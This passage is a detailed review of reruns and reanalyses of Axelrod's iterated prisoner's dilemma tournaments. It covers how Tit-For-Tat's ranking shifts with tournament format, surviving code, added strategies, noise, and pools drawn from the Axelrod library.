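The original code has not survived, so later reruns rely on Axelrod's short descriptions. The Axelrod library's *Running Axelrod’s First Tournament* repeats the round robin five times, as Axelrod did, and reports that Tit-For-Tat typically does not win. The winner changes with the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. Stein and Rapoport's program wins with one seed, Grofman's with another and Tit-For-Tat with a third.

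Luck may be only part of the explanation. Un peu de math's blog post *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019) ran 500 repetitions with an earlier version of the library. Grofman won and Tit-For-Tat came eighth. Either the programs differ from the originals, or Axelrod's five runs were unusually favourable to Tit-For-Tat. The rules for Grofman are also uncertain. The blog post's version copies its opponent for five rounds near the start, while the library's current version does not.

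In the library's current code, Graaskamp copies Tit-For-Tat's previous move once it has recognised Tit-For-Tat. By then the two programs are already taking turns defecting, so they continue to do so until round 200. Following the code by hand gives each of them 150 + 75 × 5 = 525 points. In 1980 each earned 597, so the original Graaskamp must have restored cooperation somehow. The difference of 72 points is larger than Tit-For-Tat's winning margin of 61. If all the other scores had stayed the same, the library's version of Graaskamp would have given first place to Tideman and Chieruzzi's program.

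All four reruns still have the same eight nice programs in the top eight places.

### A tournament in two stages

Rapoport and colleagues kept Axelrod's match scores but changed the format. They divided the fifteen entries into three groups of five, held a round robin in each group, and sent the three winners to a final round robin. They did this for all 756,756 ways of assigning the entries to the three groups.

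| Entry | Reached the final | Won the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Tit-For-Tat | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |

Tit-For-Tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only about a quarter of the finals it played. Rapoport and colleagues think this confirms that it originally won because of the kingmakers, which rarely get through the group stage. Together, the eight nice entries won 99.7% of the tournaments.

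When only nice programs reach the final, however, their scores differ almost entirely because of the last two rounds. In one of the paper's examples, Stein and Rapoport's program scored 1,796 points, including self-play, while Tit-For-Tat and Nydegger each scored 1,795. Stein and Rapoport's program won because it defected at the end of each match. The two programs that do this won 54.8% of all the tournaments. The results show that the format matters, but they also reflect a fixed match length, which allowed programs to plan for the last round. They are weak evidence that these two programs were better at establishing or maintaining cooperation.

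A round robin among the top eight has the same limitation. Stein and Rapoport's program wins with 4,794 total points, followed by Tideman and Chieruzzi's with 4,793. The paper describes Tit-For-Tat as tied for last, but the scores in its matrix put it in a five-way tie for third with 4,790, one point ahead of Grofman. Only five points separate first from last, so the order reflects little except who defected at the end.

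### Points or matches won

Rapoport and colleagues argue that Axelrod never justified ranking programs by total points. Their alternative is to rank them by matches won, as many sports do. Tit-For-Tat then comes last, because it cannot win a match. Across all fifteen entries, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, with noise and multiple entries per competitor, programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points (a correlation of −0.45).

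Joss is a variant of Tit-For-Tat that defects 10% of the time after its opponent has cooperated. In one match against Tit-For-Tat, Joss defected without provocation in round 6. Tit-For-Tat retaliated in round 7, Joss retaliated in round 8, and the two kept taking turns defecting. Joss defected without provocation again in round 25, after which both programs defected for the rest of the match. Joss won by 241 points to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

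In the reprinted scores, Joss won twelve matches, the most of any program, although it finished twelfth on points. The paper's text instead names Feld, another variant of Tit-For-Tat, as the leader with twelve wins, but the reprinted scores show only ten. The conflict seems to come from small copying errors, since two of Feld's matches that appear as a tie and a loss in the reprinted scores are wins in Axelrod's original figures, which puts Feld level with Joss.

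Behr (1981) raised the same question soon after the tournament in *Nice Guys Finish Last—Sometimes*, which rescored the results by how consistently programs outscored their opponents and by how much. The best programs on these measures usually cooperated until provoked but sometimes took advantage of cooperative opponents. Benítez López (2018) also re-examined Axelrod's scores and argued that choosing a winner should consider confrontation as well as cooperation.

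Ranking by wins changes what the players are trying to achieve. If only the difference between the two scores matters, the game becomes zero-sum, and mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection because both leave the players level. Defecting against a cooperator gains 5 points on the opponent and cooperating against a defector loses 5, so Always Defect can never lose a match.

Total points are the better measure for someone who wants to do well and doesn't mind if others do too. Under the rules, Axelrod's entrants were also supposed to maximise total points. Rapoport and colleagues reply that most of the programs look designed to win individual matches. If so, many entrants misjudged the task, and Tit-For-Tat benefited from competing against programs built for a different goal.

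### Different payoffs and different entrants

Rapoport and colleagues also question the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They cite experiments by Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah in which people played seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated between 26.8% and 77.4% of the time, depending on the payoffs. The least cooperative version paid 50 points for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −50 for cooperating alone.

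The paper suggests raising the 50 to 200 and lowering the −50 to −200, and conjectures that Tit-For-Tat might not win under these values. A player who cooperates alone for one round would then lose 200 points, as much as 200 rounds of mutual cooperation would earn. Under Axelrod's payoffs, that player would give up 3 of a possible 600 points. Tit-For-Tat always risks one such round because it cooperates first. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't rerun the tournament to test it. Axelrod's published scores can't be used to test it either, because they don't show how often each combination of moves occurred. Some programs, including Downing, would also have chosen different moves under different payoffs.

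Axelrod accepted that a single tournament could not settle which strategy was best, so he held a second. He sent the entrants an analysis of the first tournament, which covered the kingmakers and the three rules that would have won it. In the second tournament, no program could plan for the last round. Tit-For-Tat won again, beating 61 other submissions, most of them from people who had not entered the first tournament, as well as Random.

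## Adding new entrants to an old tournament

Axelrod's second tournament drew submissions from six countries, mostly through announcements in journals for users of small computers. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Tit-For-Tat won with an average of 434.73 points a match, and the runner-up, a program by Danny Champion, averaged 433.88. Unbroken cooperation over a match of average length, 151 rounds, was worth 453 points.

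The winner led by less than one point, so different random numbers or a few extra entrants might have produced a different winner. Because the entrants' code survives, researchers can test both possibilities.

### Entrants who knew the first result

Many entrants concluded from Axelrod's analysis of the first tournament that nice, forgiving programs did well, and 39 of the 62 submissions were nice. Others expected forgiving opponents and tried to exploit them.

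David Gladstein's program, which Axelrod called Tester, belongs to the second group. It defects in round 1 to test how the opponent reacts. If the opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates and then plays Tit-For-Tat for the rest of the match. Otherwise it cooperates in rounds 2 and 3 and defects every other round after that. Tit-For-Two-Tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it cooperates with Tester throughout. It earned only about 227 points a match against Tester, compared with 452 for Tit-For-Tat.

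The biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit-For-Two-Tats, which would have won the first tournament but finished only 24th in the second. Two entries of Revised Downing, another rule that would have won the first, finished 38th and 40th. Tester exploited those too, although it finished only 46th.

Tit-For-Tat did much better against programs that were not nice than it had in the first tournament. It earned 453 points in each of its 39 matches against nice entries, counting self-play. Based on its total score, it averaged 405 points in the other 24 matches, or 2.68 points a round, compared with 1.98 against such entries in the first tournament. Entrants now knew that Tit-For-Tat might be in the pool, and a program that kept provoking it would hurt its own score. Even Tester stops its unprovoked defections once Tit-For-Tat has retaliated against the first.

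Knight and colleagues found that 75% of all moves in their reconstruction were cooperative. Only entries in the bottom 14% of the original ranking cooperated less than half the time. The team attributes the high rate of cooperation to publicity for the first tournament's result, which led many entrants to imitate Tit-For-Tat or design programs that would cooperate with it.

### Running the surviving code

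The University of Michigan hosts Fortran code for all 63 entries, though not the final version of the program that ran the tournament. Knight and colleagues changed the code only as much as modern compilers required and connected it to the Axelrod library. In each round, the library gives an entry the opponent's last move, the round number, both scores, a random number and the entry's own last move. The original code then returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. Running the original code avoids the main weakness of the first tournament's reruns, which relied on programs rebuilt from short descriptions.

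Knight and colleagues kept Axelrod's five match lengths. One of them, 156 rounds, had been inferred, but it also appears in a list he made later. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, and nobody can now recover the random numbers he used, so Knight and colleagues ran it 25,000 times with different random numbers.

| Entry | Rank in 1980 | Points per round in 1980 | Rank in reruns | Points per round in reruns | Reruns won |
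|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-For-Tat | 1 | 2.879 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| Champion | 2 | 2.873 | 12 | 2.791 | 0% |
| Borufsen (k42r) | 3 | 2.859 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
| Cave | 4 | 2.833 | 4 | 2.826 | 0% |
| William Adams | 5 | 2.828 | 3 | 2.826 | 0.4% |
| Harrington | 8 | 2.818 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.3% |

The 1980 figures are Axelrod's match scores divided by 151. Tit-For-Tat has the highest average, but more than a third of the runs had another winner, usually Otto Borufsen's program (k42r in the code). Forty of the 63 entries changed rank, most by one to three places.

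Borufsen's program normally plays much like Tit-For-Tat, but it also has rules for escaping mutual defection and the alternating defections that can trap two copies of Tit-For-Tat. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated and switches to defection if the opponent seems random or very uncooperative. In a pool where most opponents cooperated anyway, these additions were not quite enough to beat Tit-For-Tat on average.

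### The fall of Champion

Champion's program cooperates for ten rounds and plays Tit-For-Tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the opponent defected in the previous round, the opponent has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and a random number between 0 and 1 is higher than the opponent's cooperation rate.

To calculate that rate, the program counts the opponent's cooperative moves, but the surviving code never resets the count to zero at the start of a match. Axelrod (1996), in *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)*, tells users to choose a compiler setting that preserves such values between calls. A program needs this setting to keep a count during a match, but without a reset the count also carries over into the next match. The new opponent then appears more cooperative than it is, and Champion's program retaliates less often than it should after round 25.

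Knight and colleagues added the missing reset. They don't know whether the bug affected the 1980 results, because the count would have started at zero even without the reset if Axelrod ran every match separately. The documentation doesn't settle this, since it describes a compiler he used in the 1990s.

Luck is unlikely to explain Champion's original second place. The corrected program outscored the programs now ranked second or third in only one of the 25,000 runs. Tit-For-Tat and k42r also score within 0.002 points a round of their 1980 results, while Champion scores 0.082 points a round less than it did then, or about 12 points a match. A separate Python version, written from Axelrod's description, also dropped in the ranking. The most likely explanation is that the Champion program that played in 1980 behaved differently from the one that survives.

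### Five representative opponents

Axelrod wanted to know which opponents mattered most in a matrix of 63 by 63 scores. He used stepwise regression, which adds predictors to a formula one at a time, and found that scores against just five entries predicted a program's average over the whole pool. The predicted average is 120 points plus the program's score against each of the five, multiplied by a weight:

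| Representative | Author | Rank in 1980 | Axelrod's weight | Weight in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 6 | Graaskamp and Katzen | 6 | 0.202 | 0.232 |
| Revised State Transition | Pinkley | 30 | 0.198 | 0.188 |
| Ruler | Robert Adams | 35 | 0.110 | 0.072 |
| Tester | Gladstein | 46 | 0.072 | 0.064 |
| Tranquilizer | Feathers | 27 | 0.086 | 0.114 |

Tranquilizer cooperates for one or two dozen rounds and then begins to defect unprovoked, more often if the opponent tolerates it. Revised State Transition estimates how the opponent responds to each combination of moves and chooses its own moves accordingly.

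Tit-For-Two-Tats is an example of how the weights work. It averaged 26.9 points less than Tit-For-Tat over the whole tournament. Against Tester it scored 224.6 points less, which, multiplied by Tester's weight of 0.072, accounts for 16.2 points of the difference in averages. Its 56-point deficit against Tranquilizer accounts for another 4.8, and about six points remain unexplained. Each match counts for 1/63 of the average, so the match against Tester directly lowered Tit-For-Two-Tats' average by only 3.6 points relative to Tit-For-Tat's. Tester's weight is more than four times 1/63 because programs that scored badly against Tester tended to score badly against other opponents too.

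The formula fits the rerun by Knight and colleagues about as well as it fitted the original tournament. Its R², the share of the variation in scores that it explains, is 0.957 for the rerun and 0.958 for the original. Knight and colleagues give the original R² as 0.979, but that is the correlation between Axelrod's predicted and actual scores, which has to be squared to get R². They also tried different numbers of predictors and found little improvement beyond five. Axelrod later used eight representatives in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), and these explained 98% of the variation.

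The formula separates strong programs from weak ones much better than it ranks the leaders or predicts the winner. Axelrod's predictions were usually within ten points of the actual averages, but the top nine entries scored within ten points of one another. The weights also describe only this pool, because Axelrod chose the five representatives after seeing all the results.

### Axelrod's hypothetical tournaments

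Axelrod used the formula to test whether Tit-For-Tat's victory depended on the mix of entries. He treated each representative as having a "constituency", meaning the part of the pool whose effect its weight captures, and calculated what would happen if one constituency were five times as large. A program's new score is

new score = old score + 4 × weight × score against the representative

He did this for each of the five representatives, and once for the part of the scores the formula left unexplained. Tit-For-Tat won five of the six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the sixth.

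Axelrod called this a very strong result, but his published scores make it look weaker. No entry scored higher than Tit-For-Tat against Rule 6 or Tester, so enlarging either constituency could not have cost it first place. Every nice entry scored 453 points against each of Rule 6, Revised State Transition and Ruler, so enlarging those constituencies adds the same amount to their scores and cannot change their order. In the tournament with the enlarged unexplained part, Tit-For-Tat beat Champion by only about half a point.

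The tournament that Tit-For-Tat lost was the one with a larger constituency for Revised State Transition. The winner was a program by Robert Leyland that had finished 49th in the actual tournament. It starts by cooperating, then tests how much it can defect without retaliation. Against Revised State Transition, it scored 90 points more than Tit-For-Tat did. The larger constituency therefore gained it 71 points (90 × 4 × 0.198), more than the 50 by which it had trailed. Leyland's program won 0.8% of the 25,000 reruns.

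### One to four more entrants

Axelrod's hypothetical tournaments changed only the weights of opponents already in the pool, whereas Knight and colleagues added new opponents to the 1980 pool. The Axelrod library had 209 strategies that were not in that pool, and they tried adding every possible set of one to four of them, for a total of 78,760,605 tournaments.

The rankings for every smaller pool were calculated from the results of one large tournament with all 272 strategies, so the matches didn't have to be replayed for each pool. The large tournament repeated each match length 250 times.

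| Strategies added | Tournaments | Won by Tit-For-Tat | Won by k42r | Won by an added strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

A few other original entries won the remaining tournaments.

Knight and colleagues write that one extra entrant "substantially increases the probability" of a Tit-For-Tat win, from 63% of reruns to about 85%, but the two percentages measure different things. The 63% is the share of random seeds that give Tit-For-Tat the win when the pool stays the same and only luck varies. The 85% is the share of added strategies that leave it in first place, with scores based on many repetitions, so luck has much less influence. Tit-For-Tat already has the highest average score in the original pool. It stays first with 177 of the 209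 added strategies and loses first place with the other 32, so these figures don't show that an extra entrant helps it.

The added strategies almost never won, but they changed the order of Tit-For-Tat and k42r, as the kingmakers had changed the order of the leaders in the first tournament. In the reruns, Tit-For-Tat leads k42r by an average of only 0.017 points a round, or about 1.1 points a round when summed over 63 opponents. One new opponent can reverse that lead if k42r scores 1.1 points a round more against it than Tit-For-Tat does. This can happen if Tit-For-Tat gets stuck in mutual defection, earning 1 point a round, while k42r restores cooperation and earns 3.

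Tit-For-Tat's reported win rate with four added strategies is puzzlingly high, at 75.4%. If it won only when every added strategy was one of the 177 that leave it first when added alone, it would win 71.7% of the tournaments with two additions, 60.6% with three and 51.2% with four. The reported results for two and three additions match these figures almost exactly. Knight and colleagues note that the win rate rises again at four additions but don't explain why. Until someone does, the results for one to three additions are better evidence than the much larger set of tournaments with four.

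### Adding a whole tournament

Knight and colleagues also added all the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, which had 19 entries and tested the newly discovered zero-determinant strategies. Tit-For-Tat dropped to fourth:

| Rank | Strategy | Points per round | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZD-GTFT-2 | 2.834 | 0.926 |
| 2 | k42r | 2.825 | 0.903 |
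| 3 | Generous Tit-For-Tat | 2.819 | 0.941 |
| 4 | Tit-For-Tat | 2.812 | 0.888 |

The two newcomers above it are more forgiving relatives of Tit-For-Tat. Generous Tit-For-Tat cooperates after an opponent's defection with probability 1/3. ZD-GTFT-2 is a zero-determinant strategy. According to Axelrod-Python, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if only the opponent defected in the previous round, with probability 1/4 if both did, and always otherwise. Other zero-determinant strategies finished throughout the ranking, so being of this type was not enough to do well.

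When Knight and colleagues added each Axelrod library strategy alone to the 1980 pool, none of them won. ZD-GTFT-2 is in that library, so its first place here depended on the other strategies added with it. The pool was still highly cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of about 0.73, and the 1980 entries made up at least three-quarters of it.

### The 272-strategy pool

In the full pool, the 209 library strategies outnumber the 63 original entries by more than three to one. The average cooperation rate falls to 0.626, and trained strategies, whose parameters were set by an optimisation algorithm, take eleven of the top sixteen places. The winner, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, averages 2.802 points a round. The best untrained strategy, Omega TFT, comes third with 2.786.

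The best of the original 63 entries, k42r, finishes sixteenth with 2.735 points a round, so Tit-For-Tat finishes lower than that. The leading strategies cooperate with one another but not with many of the lower-ranked ones, and Knight and colleagues think that exploiting these weaker opponents contributes to the leaders' success. In Axelrod's second tournament, trying to exploit opponents usually provoked enough retaliation to cancel the gain. Exploitation works better when a program can tell which opponents will retaliate and the pool contains enough that won't.

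The library is a skewed sample of possible strategies, with several trained strategies of similar design and two versions of Gradual, both of which finish in the top sixteen. If their training opponents included a few of the library's strategies, the trained entries would also have an advantage that the 1980 entrants never had. The result shows that Tit-For-Tat's first place does not carry over to this collection, but it does not show how Tit-For-Tat would rank in another varied pool.

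### Adding errors

Noise changes the results of the original tournament even without new entrants. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of flipping, the cooperation rate among the 63 entries fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and several programs rose from the middle of the ranking to the top. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for Tit-For-Tat. Borufsen's k42r finished tenth, still ahead of Tit-For-Tat.

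Axelrod had tried something similar with his first tournament. He gave players a 1% chance of misreading the opponent's previous move, and Tit-For-Tat won again. The two results are compatible because both the pool and the type of error were different. A player who misreads a move reacts to something that didn't happen, while a flipped move is a real defection or cooperation that both players' programs can take into account.

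The entrants had no reason to prepare for noise, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not entirely fair to them. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe two ways to adapt a strategy based on reciprocity: generosity, which leaves some defections unpunished, and contrition, which accepts punishment for one's own accidental defection without retaliating. Entrants who knew that moves could flip might have included either.

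Some of the 1980 programs still did well under noise. In the 272-strategy pool, the best of them ranked fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate entries were over-engineered for the cooperative, error-free conditions of 1980. This fits k42r, whose rules for ending a run of retaliation are useful only if such runs occur. But the best of the 63 programs was picked after the results were known, so its high ranks are weaker evidence that it handles noise well than the same ranks would be for a program chosen in advance.

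### How hard Tit-For-Tat is to unseat

Knight and colleagues conclude that Tit-For-Tat is very hard to displace when most opponents come from the original pool. The single additions only partly support this, since Tit-For-Tat stays first in 177 of the 209 cases but k42r is always close behind. The claim is also too broad, because the Stewart and Plotkin additions put three strategies above Tit-For-Tat while the original entries were still a large majority. The ranking depends less on the number of newcomers than on how differently the leaders score against them.

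They also conclude that more complex strategies can beat Tit-For-Tat in varied or noisy pools. The best evidence is the comparison with k42r, because both programs date from 1980 and nobody trained either of them on the newer opponents. Tit-For-Tat has the higher average in the original pool, but k42r finishes ahead in the pool with Stewart and Plotkin's strategies, in the 272-strategy pool and in the original pool with noise. However, all the newcomers come from one software library, so the percentages depend on which strategies its contributors happened to add. Pools drawn at random, in many sizes and with different amounts of noise, give a better idea of how often each strategy does well.

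## Rankings across thousands of different pools

A single tournament gives each strategy one rank. Running tournaments with many different pools shows how well a strategy usually does and how much its success depends on the other entries. The organiser still has to decide where the pools come from. Researchers have used all the subsets of a short list, random draws from a software library, and complete sets of the rules possible with a given memory length.

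### Every pool that twenty strategies can form

Marinoff's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (about 1990), ranks twenty strategies in every possible pool of two or more of them. The twenty include all five baselines, several programs from Axelrod's tournaments and some of Marinoff's own. Matches last 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs, and scores include self-play.

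Each of the 20 strategies is either in a pool or out of it, which makes 2^20 combinations. Leaving out the empty pool and the 20 pools with a single entry gives 2^20 − 21 = 1,048,555. Marinoff's thesis reports 616,666 because he lists pool sizes with equal numbers of combinations, such as 2 and 18, on one line and counts each line only once. The results depend only on the number of pools each strategy appears in, which Marinoff correctly gives as 2^19 − 1 = 524,287.

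Marinoff measures a strategy's success by its efficiency. In a pool of r strategies, first place earns r − 1 points, second place r − 2, and last place none. Tied strategies all get the points for the place they share. A strategy's efficiency is its total points divided by the most it could have earned. For example, the strategy MAE played in nineteen pools of size 19 and came second twelve times, third three times, fourth twice and sixth twice. Its efficiency is therefore (12×17 + 3×16 + 2×15 + 2×13) / (19×18) = 90.1%. For pools of a given size, efficiency is 1 minus the average normalised rank.

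| Efficiency (%) by pool size | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 19 | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 52.6 | 61.7 | 74.0 | **81.3** | **88.2** | **96.6** | **100** | **88.8** |
| MAE | 78.9 | 78.9 | **79.3** | 79.8 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 90.1 | 81.6 |
| Shubik | **100** | 84.5 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 89.8 | 81.2 |
| Grudger | **100** | **87.4** | 78.5 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 77.7 |
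| Tit-For-Tat | **100** | 80.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| Always Defect | 42.1 | 36.8 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 28.1 |
| Always Cooperate | 47.4 | 25.7 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

MAC and MAE are similar to Downing but more cooperative. For the first 100 rounds they choose at random, MAC cooperating with probability 9/10 and MAE with probability 5/7. From round 101 they play whichever move has earned more on average so far.

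Tit-For-Tat reaches 100% in pools of two only because self-play counts. In a pool with Always Defect, it earns 999 points from the match between them and 3,000 from playing a copy of itself. Always Defect earns 1,004 points from their match and 1,000 from playing its own copy.

Grudger leads in pools of three and four, MAE in pools of five and six, and MAC in all larger pools. MAC probably rises because it needs opponents it can exploit, and larger pools are more likely to include them. Its two highest scores came against Always Cooperate and Nydegger. It beat Always Cooperate by 4,824 points to 264. Among pools that include MAC, about 80% of those with three strategies contain neither of these opponents, compared with 26% of those with ten and none of those with nineteen.

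Ranks vary widely in the medium-sized pools. MAC won 53% of the pools of ten it entered but sometimes finished as low as ninth. Tit-For-Tat won 3.5%. Tester came first 6,724 times and last seven times. Every strategy except Nydegger won at least one pool of this size. Marinoff concludes that no strategy, and no family of related strategies, is absolutely superior. MAC has the best overall record, but it does worse in pools of two and three than any of the next five strategies.

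The overall figures mostly describe medium-sized pools, because there are many more of them. Pools of eight to thirteen strategies account for 83% of each strategy's appearances, and pools of two to four account for 0.2%. An organiser who cared equally about every pool size would have to give each size the same weight in the average.

Using every subset removes the choice of which pools to report, but Marinoff still chose the twenty strategies. Five of them, including Random, ignore the opponent, and four are versions of the same payoff-maximising program. Marinoff also chose matches of 1,000 rounds to give slow-starting strategies time to reach their best play. MAC plays at random for 100 rounds, which is a tenth of such a match but half of one of Axelrod's 200-round matches. All the rankings also reuse one set of scores between the twenty strategies. The top six and bottom six by overall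 efficiency are in the same order as in the single tournament with all twenty, so the million smaller pools are better evidence of the effect of pool size than of how these strategies would do against new opponents.

### Random draws from a library

A much longer list makes it impossible to try every subset, but researchers can draw pools at random. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, did this with 195 strategies from the Axelrod library. They repeated the following steps about 11,400 times:

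1. Choose a pool size between 3 and 195, then draw that many strategies.
2. Choose a match length from 1 to 200 rounds, a noise level and a probability that the match ends after each round.
3. Run four tournaments with the same pool: a standard one, one with noise, one with matches of random length, and one with both.

The tournaments leave out self-play. Because the pools differ in size, Glynatsi and colleagues compare strategies by median normalised rank. Their main results use only the tournaments in which noise and the ending probability were at most 0.1, which leaves 1,150 with noise, 1,134 with random length and 117 with both. The table gives the leaders and their median normalised ranks, on a scale where 0 is first place and 1 is last:

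| Tournament type | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Evolved HMM 5 (0.007) | Evolved FSM 16 (0.010) | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (0.011) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.017) |
| Noise | DBS (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.008) | Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (0.013) | BackStabber (0.024) |
| Random length | Evolved FSM 16 (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.013) | MEM2 (0.027) | Evolved HMM 5 (0.043) |
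| Both | Raider (0.022) | MEM2 (0.037) | Prober 3 (0.039) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.048) |

The strategies with "Evolved" in their names were trained, and DBS was designed for noise. DBS's median of 0 shows only that it won at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered, although the paper says it means that DBS won all of them. The same applies to Evolved FSM 16 in matches of random length.

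Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no single strategy does well in all types of tournament, though a few generalise better than the rest. Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 is a strong exception. It ranks in the top four for all four types, and its median rank is always within the top 5% of the pool. No other strategy ranks in the top fifteen for all four.

Tit-For-Tat is not in the top fifteen for any of them. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gives Tit-For-Tat's median normalised rank in standard tournaments as 0.34, based on 5,114 pools. In a pool of 100, that is about 35th place. Marinoff's overall efficiency of 67.9% for Tit-For-Tat corresponds to an average normalised rank of 0.32. The two figures are close for such different collections, although one is a median and the other a mean. Gradual had a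 better median than Tit-For-Tat in every tournament type except the one that combines noise with random length, but its results were more extreme in both directions.

The earlier version also shows how much the results depend on the range of noise and match lengths. Ending probabilities were drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so half the tournaments had matches averaging less than two rounds, and Always Defect had the second-best median rank, 0.014. This fits the earlier calculation that defecting at once against Grudger scores more than cooperating when the chance of another round is below one half. When Glynatsi and Knight kept only ending probabilities below 0.1, Always Defect dropped out of the top fifteen. When noise is above one half, a strategy usually makes the opposite of the move it chose.

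The reported correlation between pool size and normalised rank is zero in every type of tournament, but pool size could still affect how individual strategies rank. Normalised ranks run from 0 to 1 in every pool, so their average is always about one half. When a strategy like MAC ranks higher in larger pools, others must rank lower, and the two effects cancel out in a correlation across all strategies. Detecting such an effect requires looking at each strategy separately, as Marinoff did.

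A uniform draw gives every strategy in the library the same chance of selection, but the library contains several large families. The list of 195 includes:

- 22 "Meta" strategies, which consult a team of other strategies and combine their moves
- 13 trained strategies with "Evolved" or "PSO Gambler" in their names
- 10 versions of a rule that follows the majority of the opponent's past moves
- 6 versions of Retaliate, which defects if the opponent has taken advantage of it too often

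A pool of 99 strategies drawn from this list contains eleven Meta strategies on average. Seven of the top fifteen strategies in matches of random length belong to this family, so their high rankings are hardly independent results. Glynatsi and Knight also found two pairs of identical strategies, including Tit-For-Two-Tats listed under two names. The number of strategies from each family varies between randomly drawn pools, but over many pools each family's average share matches its share of the library.

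Large pools also overlap heavily. Any two pools of 150 strategies from this list share at least 105. The thousands of tournaments therefore measure performance against this library precisely, but give much less information about opponents that its contributors never wrote.

### Cooperating as much as the rest of the pool

Glynatsi and colleagues also looked for features that successful strategies share. The table shows how some of the features they examined correlate with normalised rank. A lower rank is better, so a negative correlation means that strategies with more of the feature tended to do better.

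| Feature | Standard | Noise | Random length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation rate | −0.32 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| Cooperating after mutual cooperation | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.09 |
| Cooperating after only the opponent defected | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Cooperating after mutual defection | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Cooperative strategies did better in standard tournaments and worse in noisy ones. In all four tournament types, strategies that readily cooperated after a defection tended to rank lower.

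The team then fitted a linear regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. In standard tournaments, the model explains about 54% of the variation in normalised rank. It estimates that strategies that always cooperate after a round in which only the opponent defected rank 0.30 worse than strategies that never do. This difference is 0.41 in matches of random length but only 0.06 with noise, where many defections are accidents and punishing them is less useful.

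The regression also includes a strategy's cooperation rate divided by the pool's average. Its coefficient in standard tournaments is −0.468, which means that strategies with higher relative cooperation had lower, and therefore better, ranks. The paper misreads the negative sign as a reason to cooperate less than average. A linear model also can't show that some middle level of cooperation is best, because its predicted rank can only keep rising or keep falling as cooperation increases.

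The winners' cooperation rates are better evidence for a middle level. In standard tournaments, noisy tournaments and those with random match lengths, the winner usually cooperated about as often as the pool did on average. Some winners in tournaments with random match lengths cooperated much less, and the pattern did not hold in tournaments with both noise and random match lengths. Glynatsi and colleagues recommend that strategies adapt to the pool by matching its average cooperation rate. They suggest that this may explain Tit-For-Tat's early success, since copying the opponent keeps its cooperation rate near the pool's.

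A strategy can match the pool's average cooperation rate and still do only moderately well. Tit-For-Tat matches it almost automatically, yet its median rank is a third of the way down the pool. A program could also match it by cooperating at random with the right probability, but it would lose points to exploiters and fail to keep cooperation going with reciprocators. Winners probably end up near the average because they choose well which opponents to cooperate with and which to defect against, and the average doesn't show how to make that choice.

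Individual pools can also differ greatly from the pattern. Always Defect wins the pool of five baselines when self-play doesn't count, although the pool's average cooperation rate is about 53%. In the opposite direction, ZD-GTFT-2 cooperated far more than average when it won the expanded version of Axelrod's second tournament.

The pattern also depends on which tournaments are included. Glynatsi and colleagues write that limiting noise and ending probabilities to 0.1 does not affect their general results. But in an analysis without those limits, Glynatsi and Knight found that winners of noisy tournaments cooperated about 67% as often as the average strategy. For matches of random length, they recommended cooperating only 10% as often as the median strategy. Matching the average cooperation rate is therefore reasonable only in fairly long matches with little or no noise.

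### Every rule with a given memory length

If a pool contains every possible rule of some type, nobody has to choose the entries. Kretz took this approach in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma…* (2011), using rules that make no random choices. A rule that remembers only the opponent's last move needs three instructions: how to start, what to do after cooperation and what to do after defection. Each instruction is either to cooperate or to defect, so there are 2³ = 8 rules. A rule that also remembers its own last move needs five instructions, which gives 32 rules. One that instead remembers the opponent's last three moves needs fifteen, which gives 32,768.

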